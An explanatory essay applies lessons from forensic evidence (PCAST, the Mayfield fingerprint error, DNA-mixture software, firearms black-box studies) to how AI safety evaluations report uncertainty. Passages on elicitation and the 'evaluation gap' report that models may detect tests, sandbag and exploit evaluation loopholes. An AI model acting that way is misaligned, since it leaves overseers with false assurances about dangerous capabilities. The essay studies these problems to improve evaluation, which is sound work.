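# How AI Safety Evaluations Should Report Uncertainty to Decision Makers: Lessons from Forensic Evidence

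## What do AI safety evaluations and forensic examinations have in common?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network, or can help a person do it. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and outside evaluators run them too. Developers also use misuse detectors, which are classifiers or review processes that flag uses of an AI system, or material made with one, as harmful or forbidden. Regulators, courts and company boards act on the results, usually without the training or access to repeat the work.

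In a forensic comparison, an examiner looks at two items, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene and one from a suspect, and judges whether they come from the same source. Since the 1990s, scientists, lawyers and crime laboratories have argued over how to show that such a method works, how often it fails and how much an examiner may claim for it. People who test AI models now face many of the same questions.

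### From observation to decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone with little laboratory training grow a dangerous virus. Evaluators ask the model several hundred questions about failed laboratory procedures and record its answers, which are the raw observation. The quality of the answers depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training used to bring out the model's best performance, so the evaluators try several set-ups. They grade the answers against a key and compare the resulting score of 60 percent with those of human virologists. They must then judge, without an answer key, whether a model with that score on written questions would make a real difference to a novice at a laboratory bench. They conclude that the model falls below the company's danger threshold, and the developer reports this in the system card, the document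 it publishes at release to describe its tests. Executives read the conclusion and decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards.

A single conversation can trigger a misuse alert. A user asks a chatbot to improve a program that copies saved passwords out of a web browser. A classifier scores the exchange 0.93 out of 1, above the company's alert threshold of 0.9, so the text goes to a human reviewer. The request could have come from a thief or from a security consultant hired to attempt a break-in, and the reviewer has only the text and perhaps the account's history to go on. She marks the conversation as attempted theft, and the company closes the account or informs the police on that basis.

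*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI Laboratory examines a latent print, the often smudged and partial mark that a finger leaves on an object. The examiner first looks at the latent print alone and decides whether it has enough detail to be worth comparing. The most important details are the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. The examiner then puts the latent print next to a known print, which police have taken under controlled conditions, and traces the ridges in both. The examiner reaches one of three conclusions: identification, exclusion or inconclusive. The FBI requires no minimum number of matching features for an identification, but the examiner has to find more agreement than he would expect between prints from two different people. The amount required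 depends on how clear the latent print is. A second examiner checks every identification and, under the standard procedure, already knows the first examiner's conclusion. Investigators may make an arrest based on the report, and a jury may later convict.

In both AI safety evaluations and forensic examinations, the decision maker receives a conclusion and has to take the reasoning behind it largely on trust. A board member who reads "below the threshold" can't tell from it how hard the evaluators tried to get good answers out of the model. The Inspector General's office wrote in 2011 that the FBI's reports to investigators omitted even disagreements between examiners once the laboratory had resolved them. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) contrasts comparing patterns by eye with the chemical analysis of a paint scraping, where outsiders can inspect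 both the measurements and the criterion for a match. An examiner who compares patterns by eye supplies only the end result, though the court needs to know how accurate that result is. AI evaluations fall between the two, because anyone with the questions and access to the model could recompute the score, but deciding whether the score means "dangerous" or "not dangerous" is a judgment.

Experience does not show how accurate a forensic examiner is. Albright and colleagues quote a federal judge's caricature of a forensic witness who claims an error rate of zero because the defendant was convicted in every case in which he testified. The convictions do not establish his accuracy, since the juries may have convicted because they believed him. Checking his accuracy requires ground truth, which is the correct answer, known independently of the test being judged.

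### Two kinds of error and a third answer

A false positive is a report that something is present when it is not. A false negative is a report that something is absent when it is present. An inconclusive result is a finding of neither presence nor absence.

| | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Misuse detector | Fingerprint comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive** | Evaluators report a dangerous capability that the model lacks | The detector flags a harmless use | The examiner identifies someone who did not leave the print |
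| **False negative** | Evaluators report no dangerous capability in a model that has one | The detector passes a harmful use | The examiner excludes the person who left the print |
| **Inconclusive** | The results do not settle whether the model has the capability | The reviewer cannot tell whether the use was harmful | The examiner can neither identify nor exclude the person |

The National Academies' 2009 report *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* uses an invented example to show how to count the errors. An analyst sorts 200 hair samples, 100 from members of a certain group and 100 from non-members. She misses 5 of the members' samples and wrongly includes 2 of the others, which makes 5 false negatives and 2 false positives. These errors can be counted only because whoever set up the study knew where each hair came from.

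What counts as inconclusive depends partly on the laboratory's rules, so two laboratories can record the same latent print differently. Some report "inconclusive" when a latent print is too poor to identify even with perfect known prints for comparison. The FBI instead returns to the first step and declares such a print "not of value for identification", using "inconclusive" only when the known prints are inadequate.

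### How confidence in forensic science broke down

Once DNA analysis had become reliable in the 1990s, lawyers could use it to re-examine old convictions. By 2016 it had cleared 342 defendants, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of leading scientists and engineers. In many of those cases, forensic experts had wrongly told juries that similar hairs, bullets or bite marks implicated the defendant with a high degree of certainty.

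Fingerprint evidence kept its reputation longer. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people, and the Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from a plastic bag of detonators. An FBI examiner marked seven features of the print and searched for them in a database covering tens of millions of people, which returned a short list of the most similar prints. One belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners concluded that the print on the bag was his. In April the Spanish police told the FBI that the prints did not match, but the FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield in May as a material witness. An outside expert chosen by Mayfield's attorneys agreed with the FBI. About two weeks after the arrest, the Spanish police identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print. The FBI withdrew its identification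 and apologized to Mayfield, who had spent 14 days in custody.

Four experienced examiners agreed on a wrong answer partly because the prints really were similar, as the Inspector General's office explained in *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, a chapter of its 2006 report on the case. The first examiner had charted 15 features that the latent print seemed to share with Mayfield's, and the FBI later used 10 of those features to identify Daoud. Such a resemblance was far more likely with a database search than with a suspect whom detectives had found by other means. The software selects the closest prints, and when the true source isn't in the database, those are the ones most likely to fool an examiner.

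The examiners also reasoned circularly. Five of the features they had charted in the blurred latent print had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, and the investigators concluded that the examiners had seen these features in Mayfield's clear print and then read them into the latent one. An international panel of fingerprint experts found that knowledge of the first conclusion had tainted the second and third opinions. The panel also blamed the pressure of a high-profile case, but the Inspector General's office found too little evidence for that explanation. ABC News reported in *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* that one examiner did admit the laboratory might have caught the error if the candidate had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman" and not a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorism suspect.

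In 2009, a National Academies committee published a review of forensic science as a whole, which Congress had requested. The committee concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person consistently and with high certainty. It wrote that the procedure for fingerprint examination was too loosely specified to qualify as a validated method and did not guard against bias. It also objected to examiners' longstanding claim in court that the method itself had an error rate of zero and only people made mistakes. The committee found that evidence of accuracy was missing, but it did not find that examiners were usually wrong.

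The starkest numbers come from hair comparison, in which examiners judge under a microscope whether two hairs could have come from the same head. After DNA evidence exonerated three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped convict, the FBI agreed to review nearly 3,000 old cases. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) gives the interim results. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers issued it jointly with the Justice Department, the FBI and the Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions. By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 cases. In 268 of them an examiner had testified against a defendant at trial, and in 257 of those, or 96 percent, the testimony contained erroneous statements. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, 33 of them in cases with errors, and nine had already been executed. Of the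 28 examiners, 26 had made erroneous statements in testimony or laboratory reports.

The errors were in the examiners' wording. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) explains that examiners had stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, or had put a statistical weight on the resemblance. An examiner can overstate a correct comparison, so the 96 percent does not measure how often matches were wrong or how often people were wrongly convicted. A 2002 FBI study did examine wrong matches. Among 80 comparisons in which examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable, DNA testing showed that in 9 the hairs came from different people.

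In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST how scientists could help make forensic evidence more reliable. Its report, published in September 2016, distinguished between whether a method is valid in general and whether it was used properly in a particular case. PCAST also held that when a method depends on human judgment, only black-box studies can show that it works. These studies give examiners cases with known answers and count their errors, without looking at how they reason. The field has been divided over this position ever since. PCAST found fingerprint examination valid but warned that false positives were probably more common than jurors would expect. It also found DNA analysis valid for samples from one or two people, but only within narrow limits for more complex mixtures. Firearms analysis fell short because PCAST could find only one suitable study. PCAST found no adequate support for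 bite-mark analysis, hair comparison or matching a shoeprint to one particular shoe.

The FBI replied the same day. Its one-page *Comments on* the PCAST report (2016) agreed that the field needed more research money, but accused PCAST of making up its own criteria, applying them inconsistently and overlooking "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet them. Attorney General Loretta Lynch declined to adopt the recommendations, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) responded more angrily in a letter to Obama that November, pointing out that the working group had no forensic scientist and that its chair, Eric Lander, sat on the Innocence Project's board. The association also argued that comparing features is skilled technical work, for which the law does not require the kind of scientific validation PCAST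 had in mind.

PCAST had the stronger case on the overlooked studies. It invited the Justice Department and others to name them and considered more than 400 papers cited by 26 respondents. PCAST (2017) recorded in an addendum that the department said in late December it had no additional studies to offer. The dispute over criteria was harder to settle because it concerns what should count as proof. PCAST noted that none of the forensic organizations that doubted the need for black-box studies had proposed another way to establish the validity of a method that rests on judgment. The Justice Department still rejected the criteria in January 2021, after several courts had relied on the report to limit what firearms examiners could tell juries. The department argued that there is no single scientific way to validate a method and that no single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners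 and cases. The Innocence Project (2021) asked the department to retract the statement.

### Four differences

Four differences limit how much of this experience carries over to AI.

- **Ground truth about a model is rarely available.** A researcher can press a volunteer's finger on a glass and know whose print it is. Nobody can look up whether a model is capable of helping to build a weapon.
- **Models change every few months.** Evidence that a test worked on one model may not hold for its successor.
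- **The thing tested may react to the test.** A model may behave differently when its input contains signs of an evaluation, which a fingerprint cannot do.
- **The costlier error is usually the miss.** Criminal courts worry most about convicting an innocent person, whereas an evaluator who overlooks a dangerous capability may clear the way for a harmful release. Misuse detectors are a partial exception, since a false alarm can cost a blameless user an account or bring the police to the door.

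## When does a test count as validated?

A method can work well in general and still give an unreliable answer in a particular case, so PCAST judged foundational validity separately from validity as applied. Foundational validity requires evidence that the method generally gives accurate and repeatable answers at a known error rate. Validity as applied requires evidence that the examiner carried out the method properly in the case at hand and that the method suited the conditions there. This distinction follows the Federal Rules of Evidence, which require an expert to use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the facts.

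For foundational validity, PCAST asked that more than one research group test the method under realistic conditions and measure how often it gives a wrong answer. If the method requires almost no judgment, as with DNA from a single person, researchers can check it step by step. If it depends on an examiner's judgment, they have to test the examiner and method together in a black-box study. The acceptable error rate depends on how people will use the answer.

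For validity as applied, PCAST requires the individual examiner to have shown, on samples with known answers, that she can use the method. She must share her notes so that other scientists can check that she used it properly in the case at hand. She must also claim no more than the studies support. If a method has a false positive rate of 1 in 50, she can't imply that her own result is more reliable than that. And she must show that the samples in the studies resemble the sample in the case. This requirement has been a problem for software that interprets DNA mixtures.

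### DNA-mixture software at the edge of its range

A person has at most two variants, called alleles, at each place on the genome that a crime laboratory examines. The alleles appear as peaks on a chart. When several people have touched a gun, their peaks overlap, and some may be too small to detect. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele search for the combinations of DNA profiles that best explain the peaks. They then compute a likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more probable the chart is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not.

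In 2016, PCAST accepted some of these programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest contributed at least 20 percent of the DNA. There was little evidence for mixtures outside those limits. In a murder case in upstate New York that year, STRmix and TrueAllele led to different conclusions about whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA, about 1 percent of the total. The judge excluded the software evidence because nobody had sufficiently tested its validity, and the defendant was later acquitted.

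PCAST then met the developers of both programs. John Buckleton of STRmix agreed that researchers needed to test the software on different kinds of mixtures. Mark Perlin of TrueAllele thought this unnecessary because he believed it was mathematically impossible for his program's likelihood ratios to implicate the wrong person. PCAST was not persuaded. The mathematics of likelihood ratios is sound, but a program also relies on assumptions about the peaks, such as how often a real peak fails to appear, and wrong assumptions can produce wrong ratios.

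In 2018 a study of 31 laboratories extended the tested range for STRmix to five contributors, again with the person of interest contributing at least 20 percent of the DNA. Cybergenetics (2026), the company that makes TrueAllele, advertises it as validated for up to ten unknown contributors.

In *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz* (2024), a DNA sample may have come from one more person than the police laboratory had validated its software, STRmix, to handle. Police in San Diego had swabbed the sample from a handgun found in a car. STRmix does not work out how many people contributed to a mixture, so an analyst has to enter the number. The laboratory's analyst entered five, the validated maximum, and STRmix returned a likelihood ratio of 542 million for Ortiz. If the analyst had decided on six, the laboratory's manual would have required him to call the sample unsuitable and stop.

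The federal judge, Gonzalo Curiel, found a significant likelihood that the number of contributors was six or more. The defense's expert counted twelve peaks at several places on the genome, which requires at least six people, though the analyst dismissed two of the twelve as artifacts. Nobody had told the analyst that a mother and daughter had been in the car. Close relatives share alleles, so one peak could have hidden another. The sample was also smaller than recommended, and repeated testing had used up part of it. The analyst conceded that he couldn't be certain it wasn't a six-person mixture. In the 2018 study, other analysts undercounted the contributors in 64 percent of the five-person mixtures and in every six-person mixture.

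Prosecutors argued that a miscount was harmless because the resulting errors tend to favor the defendant. Curiel rejected this argument and excluded the evidence. None of the studies the prosecutors cited had examined how a miscount affects a six-person mixture. In the laboratory's own tests on five-person mixtures, undercounting had produced several false inclusions, although with ratios no higher than 539. Curiel also pointed out that if the prosecutors were right, the laboratory could run every six-person sample as a five-person one, which it did not do.

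Curiel did not find STRmix unreliable. Ortiz's lawyers had accepted its foundational validity for up to five people and disputed only its use on this sample. In 2020 a Minnesota court admitted a STRmix result for a four-person mixture, even though the laboratory often miscounted contributors, because little suggested that it had done so with that sample. In 2019 Judge William Orrick considered a program called Bullet, which a laboratory had validated for two to four contributors. He found too little evidence that the mixture before him came from only four.

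Widespread use of a program does not settle such cases. In a brief defending STRmix against the charge that nobody had tested it adequately, the State of New Jersey (2025) pointed out that 89 laboratory systems were using it in daily casework. At best, that supports foundational validity. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the US standards agency NIST, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue that general statements about reliability should not be applied to a specific case, because too many variables affect the result. They call these variables the factor space, which includes the number of contributors, each one's share, the overlap between their alleles, and the amount and quality of the DNA. Anyone judging a result needs data on known samples of similar complexity.

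Butler and colleagues could not make that judgment themselves, because laboratories publish too little detail about their validation studies. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their studies in private. The reviewers declined, reasoning that outsiders would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. The same objection applies when AI developers show confidential test results to an outside evaluator, although the outside review still has some value.

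### Can experience take the place of testing?

Like the district attorneys, many forensic practitioners thought PCAST had asked for the wrong kind of proof. According to Skene's *Up to the Courts* (2018), they argue that long training and practice can be enough to show that a method is reliable. They have some legal support, because the Supreme Court and the rules of evidence both recognize expertise based on experience. A national subcommittee of fingerprint specialists compared the work to medicine, where doctors often treat patients on judgment alone. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that an expert witness, unlike a doctor, may not follow a hunch.

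Skene's better answer is that experience is only as valuable as the feedback that comes with it. A car mechanic who wrongly blames the fuel pump finds out when she replaces it and the engine still won't start. A court could reasonably trust her after years of such feedback. But a fingerprint examiner seldom learns whether an identification was right. Research in several professions has found that practice without feedback makes experts more confident but not more accurate. Proficiency tests help little because examiners know when they are being tested and most tests are easy.

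Skene accepts that practice can make people better at spotting features, so an experienced examiner may well judge reliably how similar two prints look. But experience can't establish how often prints from two different people look that similar.

AI evaluators are more like fingerprint examiners than mechanics, because they will probably not hear about their mistakes. A virologist may question a model for weeks and conclude that it would be of little use to a terrorist. If she is wrong, she might find out if a user later got dangerous help from the model and someone reported it. But years without an attack would not show that she was right, since the model could be dangerous and nobody had tried to misuse it.

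### From a score to a risk

Skene also argues that a conclusion is valid only if every inference leading to it is valid, and that jurors tend to fill in missing steps themselves. A dangerous-capability evaluation involves a long chain of such inferences. To assess risk, the developer whose model correctly answered 60 percent of the questions about failed virology procedures first has to infer from the score how good the model is at the task itself. It then has to estimate the uplift, which is how much better people do at the task with the model than without it, and decide whether a real attacker would gain as much. Finally, it has to judge how much the attacker's gain adds to the chance or scale of an attack.

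Scores are a rough guide to skill. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 leading models across more than 500 benchmark runs. In that study, a model often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions, and rewording an instruction could make it fail. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily while their reliability barely improved. How much this matters depends on the attack. Someone breaking into a computer can try again in seconds, while someone growing a virus may lose weeks to one bad instruction from the model.

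Finding out whether a skilled model makes people more skilled requires experiments on people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports one conducted entirely on computers. Novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, for up to 13 hours on the longest, either with language models or with the internet alone. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range computed so that it would contain the true value in 95 percent of repetitions of the study, ran from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets the experts had worked on.

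These results are good evidence of uplift on written tasks, but they don't show whether a novice who answers correctly could also do the laboratory work.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organization, Active Site, brought 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They registered the design in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

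The participants had five tasks, which together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They began with a basic skill, measuring small volumes with a micropipette. They then had to keep human cells alive in culture, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The other task was to measure RNA. The researchers stated each goal but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

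The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
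|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Only nine people finished, too few to show that the models didn't help. The interval is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of its unassisted level or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Other results suggest a modest benefit. More people with models succeeded at cell culture, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that assistance multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42. They chose this analysis after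 the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, and its interval still includes no effect.

The trial does rule out, at least for these models and novices, the large improvement that the models' benchmark scores might have led people to expect. Hong and colleagues had picked the models because they did well on biology benchmarks, and leading models outscore experts on some of these. Yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. The contrast with Zhang's fourfold gain suggests that much of the help models give with on-screen tasks does not carry over to lab work. However, the two studies used different tasks and participants, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

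The trial is less useful than it looks to a company that wants to clear a model for release, because all the models in it had high scores. It therefore provides evidence about whether a high score implies real help, but hardly any about whether a low score implies no help. A developer assumes the latter when it uses questions to clear a model. Arguing that written questions overstate what a model can do for a novice, so any error will be on the side of caution, would repeat the San Diego prosecutors' argument and require the same kind of evidence. Researchers would have to run weak and strong models through the same laboratory trial and see whether the weak ones gave less help.

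The models' age matters too, because developers have released more capable ones since mid-2025. Applying the 2025 result to a model from late 2026 goes outside the factor space, much as the analyst did with a sixth contributor. Newer models could close the gap between on-screen and laboratory performance, for instance by correcting a novice's technique from photographs. In the 2025 study, 60 percent of the participants with access to models already uploaded images. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, lists further uplift studies among the most urgent work in biological security.

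Even a perfect trial would not reproduce a real attacker's circumstances. Active Site's volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, which a terrorist would have to acquire without attracting attention. But the volunteers worked alone for eight weeks, while a terrorist might have partners and a year. The last inference, from uplift to risk, also depends on how many people want to attempt such an attack and what would stop them. Laboratory experiments cannot measure that, so developers rely on expert judgment and imagined scenarios. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature.

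### Elicitation and the weak negative

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, validity as applied depends largely on elicitation, meaning how hard the evaluators try to bring out the capability. Suppose they put each question to a model once, with a plain prompt and no tools, and it fails. That is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. An attacker might get it to succeed by giving it a search engine, letting it try fifty times or, if the developer has published the model's weights, retraining it for the task.

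When a DNA sample is very small, real alleles can fail to produce a peak, so an analyst can't treat a missing peak as proof that a person never touched a gun. She has to know how often the test misses alleles in samples of that size. Likewise, an evaluator who reports a low score needs some idea of how much a better attempt would have raised it.

A success needs less support than a failure. If a model writes a working exploit, that shows it can, provided that the evaluators have ruled out leaked answers and faulty grading. This asymmetry is awkward for developers, because at release they most want to make a rule-out claim, which concludes that the model lacks a specified dangerous capability, and the quality of the elicitation matters most for that claim.

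Tests with ordinary users can underestimate what a model can contribute. In Zhang's study, models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so the novices were failing to elicit or accept the models' best answers. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training in using language models and removed the safety classifiers, which was the right choice for measuring what the models could contribute. Their results still reflect what novices could get from the models that summer, and people with another year's practice might get more.

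PCAST requires forensic examiners to disclose their notes, and AI evaluators should likewise disclose how they tested a model. A reader can't judge a negative result without knowing which prompts and tools the evaluators tried, how many attempts they allowed, whether the model refused to answer, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. If scores were still rising, the evaluators ran out of budget before they reached the model's limit.

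### The evaluation gap

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or dangerous a system will be in the real world. In Active Site's trial, for example, the models were less useful than tests had suggested. Tests can also underestimate a system, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Models also exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can raise scores without any gain in skill. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed margin in one direction.

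Better elicitation closes only part of the gap between a model's measured and actual ability. A model that recognizes a test may perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and trying more prompts may not help if the model recognizes those as tests too. The Singapore Consensus lists evaluations that still work under these conditions as a research priority, which suggests that the field does not yet have dependable ones. In 2025, several companies could not rule out, based on their tests, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

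## How are forensic error rates measured, and why are they disputed?

The black-box studies that PCAST called for measure how often examiners make mistakes, but researchers have to decide what counts as a mistake. That decision alone can change a single study's error rate from under 1 percent to over 60 percent.

### How a black-box study works

A gun leaves fine marks on each bullet it fires and each cartridge case it ejects. Firearms examiners compare these marks under a microscope to judge whether two bullets or two cases came from the same gun. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports how accurately 173 examiners made these judgments in a study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a federal research center.

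The researchers needed items whose source they knew, so they fired 28,250 shots from pistols of three models. Most of the pistols had barrels and slides that the factory had made consecutively, because such parts tend to leave similar marks, and the researchers chose steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly. In each comparison, examiners were given one questioned bullet or cartridge case and two known ones from a single gun. The questioned item came from that gun in about a third of the comparisons and from another gun of the same make and model in the rest. Many older studies had included a match for every item. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, point out that an examiner could then succeed by picking the closest candidate, which would not work in a real case where the right gun might be missing.

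The researchers advertised for volunteers through the examiners' professional association, conferences and mailing lists. Of the 256 examiners who showed interest, 173 took part. The researchers mailed them packets of 30 comparisons and told them not to discuss the comparisons with colleagues or use their laboratory's usual checks. The staff who corresponded with the examiners knew nothing about the items, so they could not give hints.

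For each comparison, the examiner reported an identification, an elimination (the firearms term for an exclusion), one of three grades of inconclusive, or that the item was unsuitable. The researchers checked the answers to 8,640 comparisons against their records. They calculated the false positive rate by dividing the wrong identifications by all conclusions about items from different guns. For bullets, the rate was 20 out of 2,842, or 0.7 percent. The false negative rate, the share of same-gun comparisons that ended in an elimination, was 41 out of 1,405, or 2.9 percent.

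### What three large studies found

The FBI's mistake in the Mayfield case led to the first large study of fingerprint examiners. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners for the FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research company. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints on a computer, from a pool of 744 pairs. The different-source pairs came from searches of a database covering 58 million people, so they included close resemblances like the one that had misled examiners in 2004. Five examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a rate of 0.1 percent. Examiners wrongly excluded the true source far more often, in 450 of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same person, or 7.5 percent. Eighty-five percent of the examiners made this error at least once.

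The FBI has since replaced that database with a larger system that can find closer resemblances, which might cause more false identifications. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on prints from the new system and found no evidence of an increase. The examiners made false identifications in 0.2 percent of their responses to pairs of prints from different sources, and one examiner made most of them.

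The table shows how examiners answered in the three studies, as a percentage of their responses. The firearms figures leave out the few items that examiners called unsuitable.

| Study | True source | Identification | Exclusion | Inconclusive | No value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | Same | 32.0 | 5.3 | 33.5 | 29.3 |
| | Different | 0.1 | 71.2 | 18.6 | 10.1 |
| Fingerprints, 2025 | Same | 62.6 | 4.2 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
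| | Different | 0.2 | 69.8 | 12.9 | 17.2 |
| Bullets, 2022 | Same | 76.6 | 2.9 | 20.5 | – |
| | Different | 0.7 | 33.8 | 65.5 | – |
| Cartridge cases, 2022 | Same | 74.4 | 1.8 | 23.9 | – |
| | Different | 0.9 | 48.5 | 50.6 | – |

Fingerprint studies reported headline false negative rates of 7.5 percent in 2011 and 4.2 percent in 2025, but most of the difference comes from how the rates were calculated. The 2011 rate is based only on latent prints that the examiner considered good enough to identify someone, while the 2025 rate is based on every response, including those where the examiner declined to compare the prints. Calculated the same way as the 2025 rate, the 2011 rate was 5.3 percent. The two studies also used different prints, so the remaining difference may not mean that examiners improved.

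### Why PCAST reported upper bounds

When a study records few errors, luck has a large effect on the measured error rate. Examiners with a true error rate of 3 percent would get through 100 comparisons without a mistake about one time in twenty, and reporting that result as an error rate of zero would mislead a jury. PCAST therefore gave an upper 95 percent confidence bound alongside each observed rate. Over many repetitions of a study, a bound computed this way would fall below the true rate only 5 percent of the time. PCAST noted in its addendum that the bound depends on the size of the study, so a small study can't support a claim of great accuracy even if its participants make no errors.

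PCAST calculated an observed false positive rate of 1 in 604 for the 2011 fingerprint study. The Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* quotes PCAST's warning that the rate, at its upper bound, "could be as high as 1 error in 306 cases". The upper bound for a second study, by the Miami-Dade police laboratory, was 1 in 18. Examiners in that study made 42 false identifications in 995 comparisons, but 35 of these may have been clerical errors. Excluding those 35 lowers the upper bound to 1 in 73.

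Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies in forensic science*, object that the phrase "could be as high as" doesn't indicate how probable such a high rate is. A report needs to give both the upper figure and the observed rate. A juror who heard only the upper figure, "1 in 18", would probably take it for the best estimate, and one who heard only the observed rate would not know how few errors it came from.

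### The dispute over inconclusives

PCAST calculated an error rate of 1 in 604 by leaving out the 455 comparisons that examiners had called inconclusive. Including them gives six errors in 4,083 comparisons, or about 1 in 680.

Suppose that examiners make 1,000 comparisons of items from different sources. They report 10 false identifications, 600 exclusions and 390 inconclusives. Their error rate depends on what happens to the 390:

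| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1% |
| Drop them | 10 ÷ 610 | 1.6% |
| Count them as errors | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40% |

The spread is even wider for the bullet comparisons in the FBI and Ames study, because examiners were inconclusive on 1,861 of the 2,842 different-source pairs. The same three calculations give error rates of 0.7, 2.0 and 66 percent.

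The researchers who run these studies generally use the first calculation, though they don't accept its label. Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive makes no claim about the source and so cannot be false. An examiner who is unsure should say so rather than guess, and many bullets are too damaged or poorly marked to support a conclusion. In *Reply to Kukucka*, which defends a study of handwriting examiners, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) wrote that they counted inconclusives as neither errors nor correct answers. That fairly describes their accuracy calculation, but in the error rate each inconclusive still increases the number of comparisons without adding to the number of errors, as a correct answer would.

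This convention is fairly recent. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022), a major supplier of proficiency tests counted inconclusives as errors until about 1998. The supplier seems to have stopped partly because firearms examiners' error rates were high.

PCAST preferred to exclude inconclusive results when calculating error rates, which makes some sense if the question is how far to trust an examiner who has reached a conclusion. Excluding them raised its figure for firearms. In an earlier Ames study, 218 examiners had a false positive rate of 1.0 percent and were inconclusive on 34 percent of different-source comparisons. Without the inconclusives, the rate is about 1.5 percent, which matches the 1 in 66 that NAAG quotes from PCAST's report. But excluding inconclusives can also make a method look more accurate than it is. Guyll and colleagues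 imagine a technique that correctly identifies one same-source pair in a hundred and is inconclusive on the other 99. Its measured accuracy would be 100 percent if the inconclusives were excluded.

Few critics want to count every inconclusive as an error. In 2020, the psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed counting only those where a panel of experts or the majority of participants judged the evidence good enough for a decision. If a panel decided that 100 of the 390 inconclusives in the example were avoidable, the error rate would be 11 percent. The statisticians Alan Dorfman and Richard Valliant would treat all inconclusives as potential errors until someone finds an objective way to sort them. These critics worry that examiners can use the category to avoid hard cases. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that an examiner who may answer "inconclusive" sets two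 thresholds and declines to decide anything between them, where she would have made most of her mistakes. She can therefore lower her error rate by moving the thresholds apart, without getting any better at comparing bullets.

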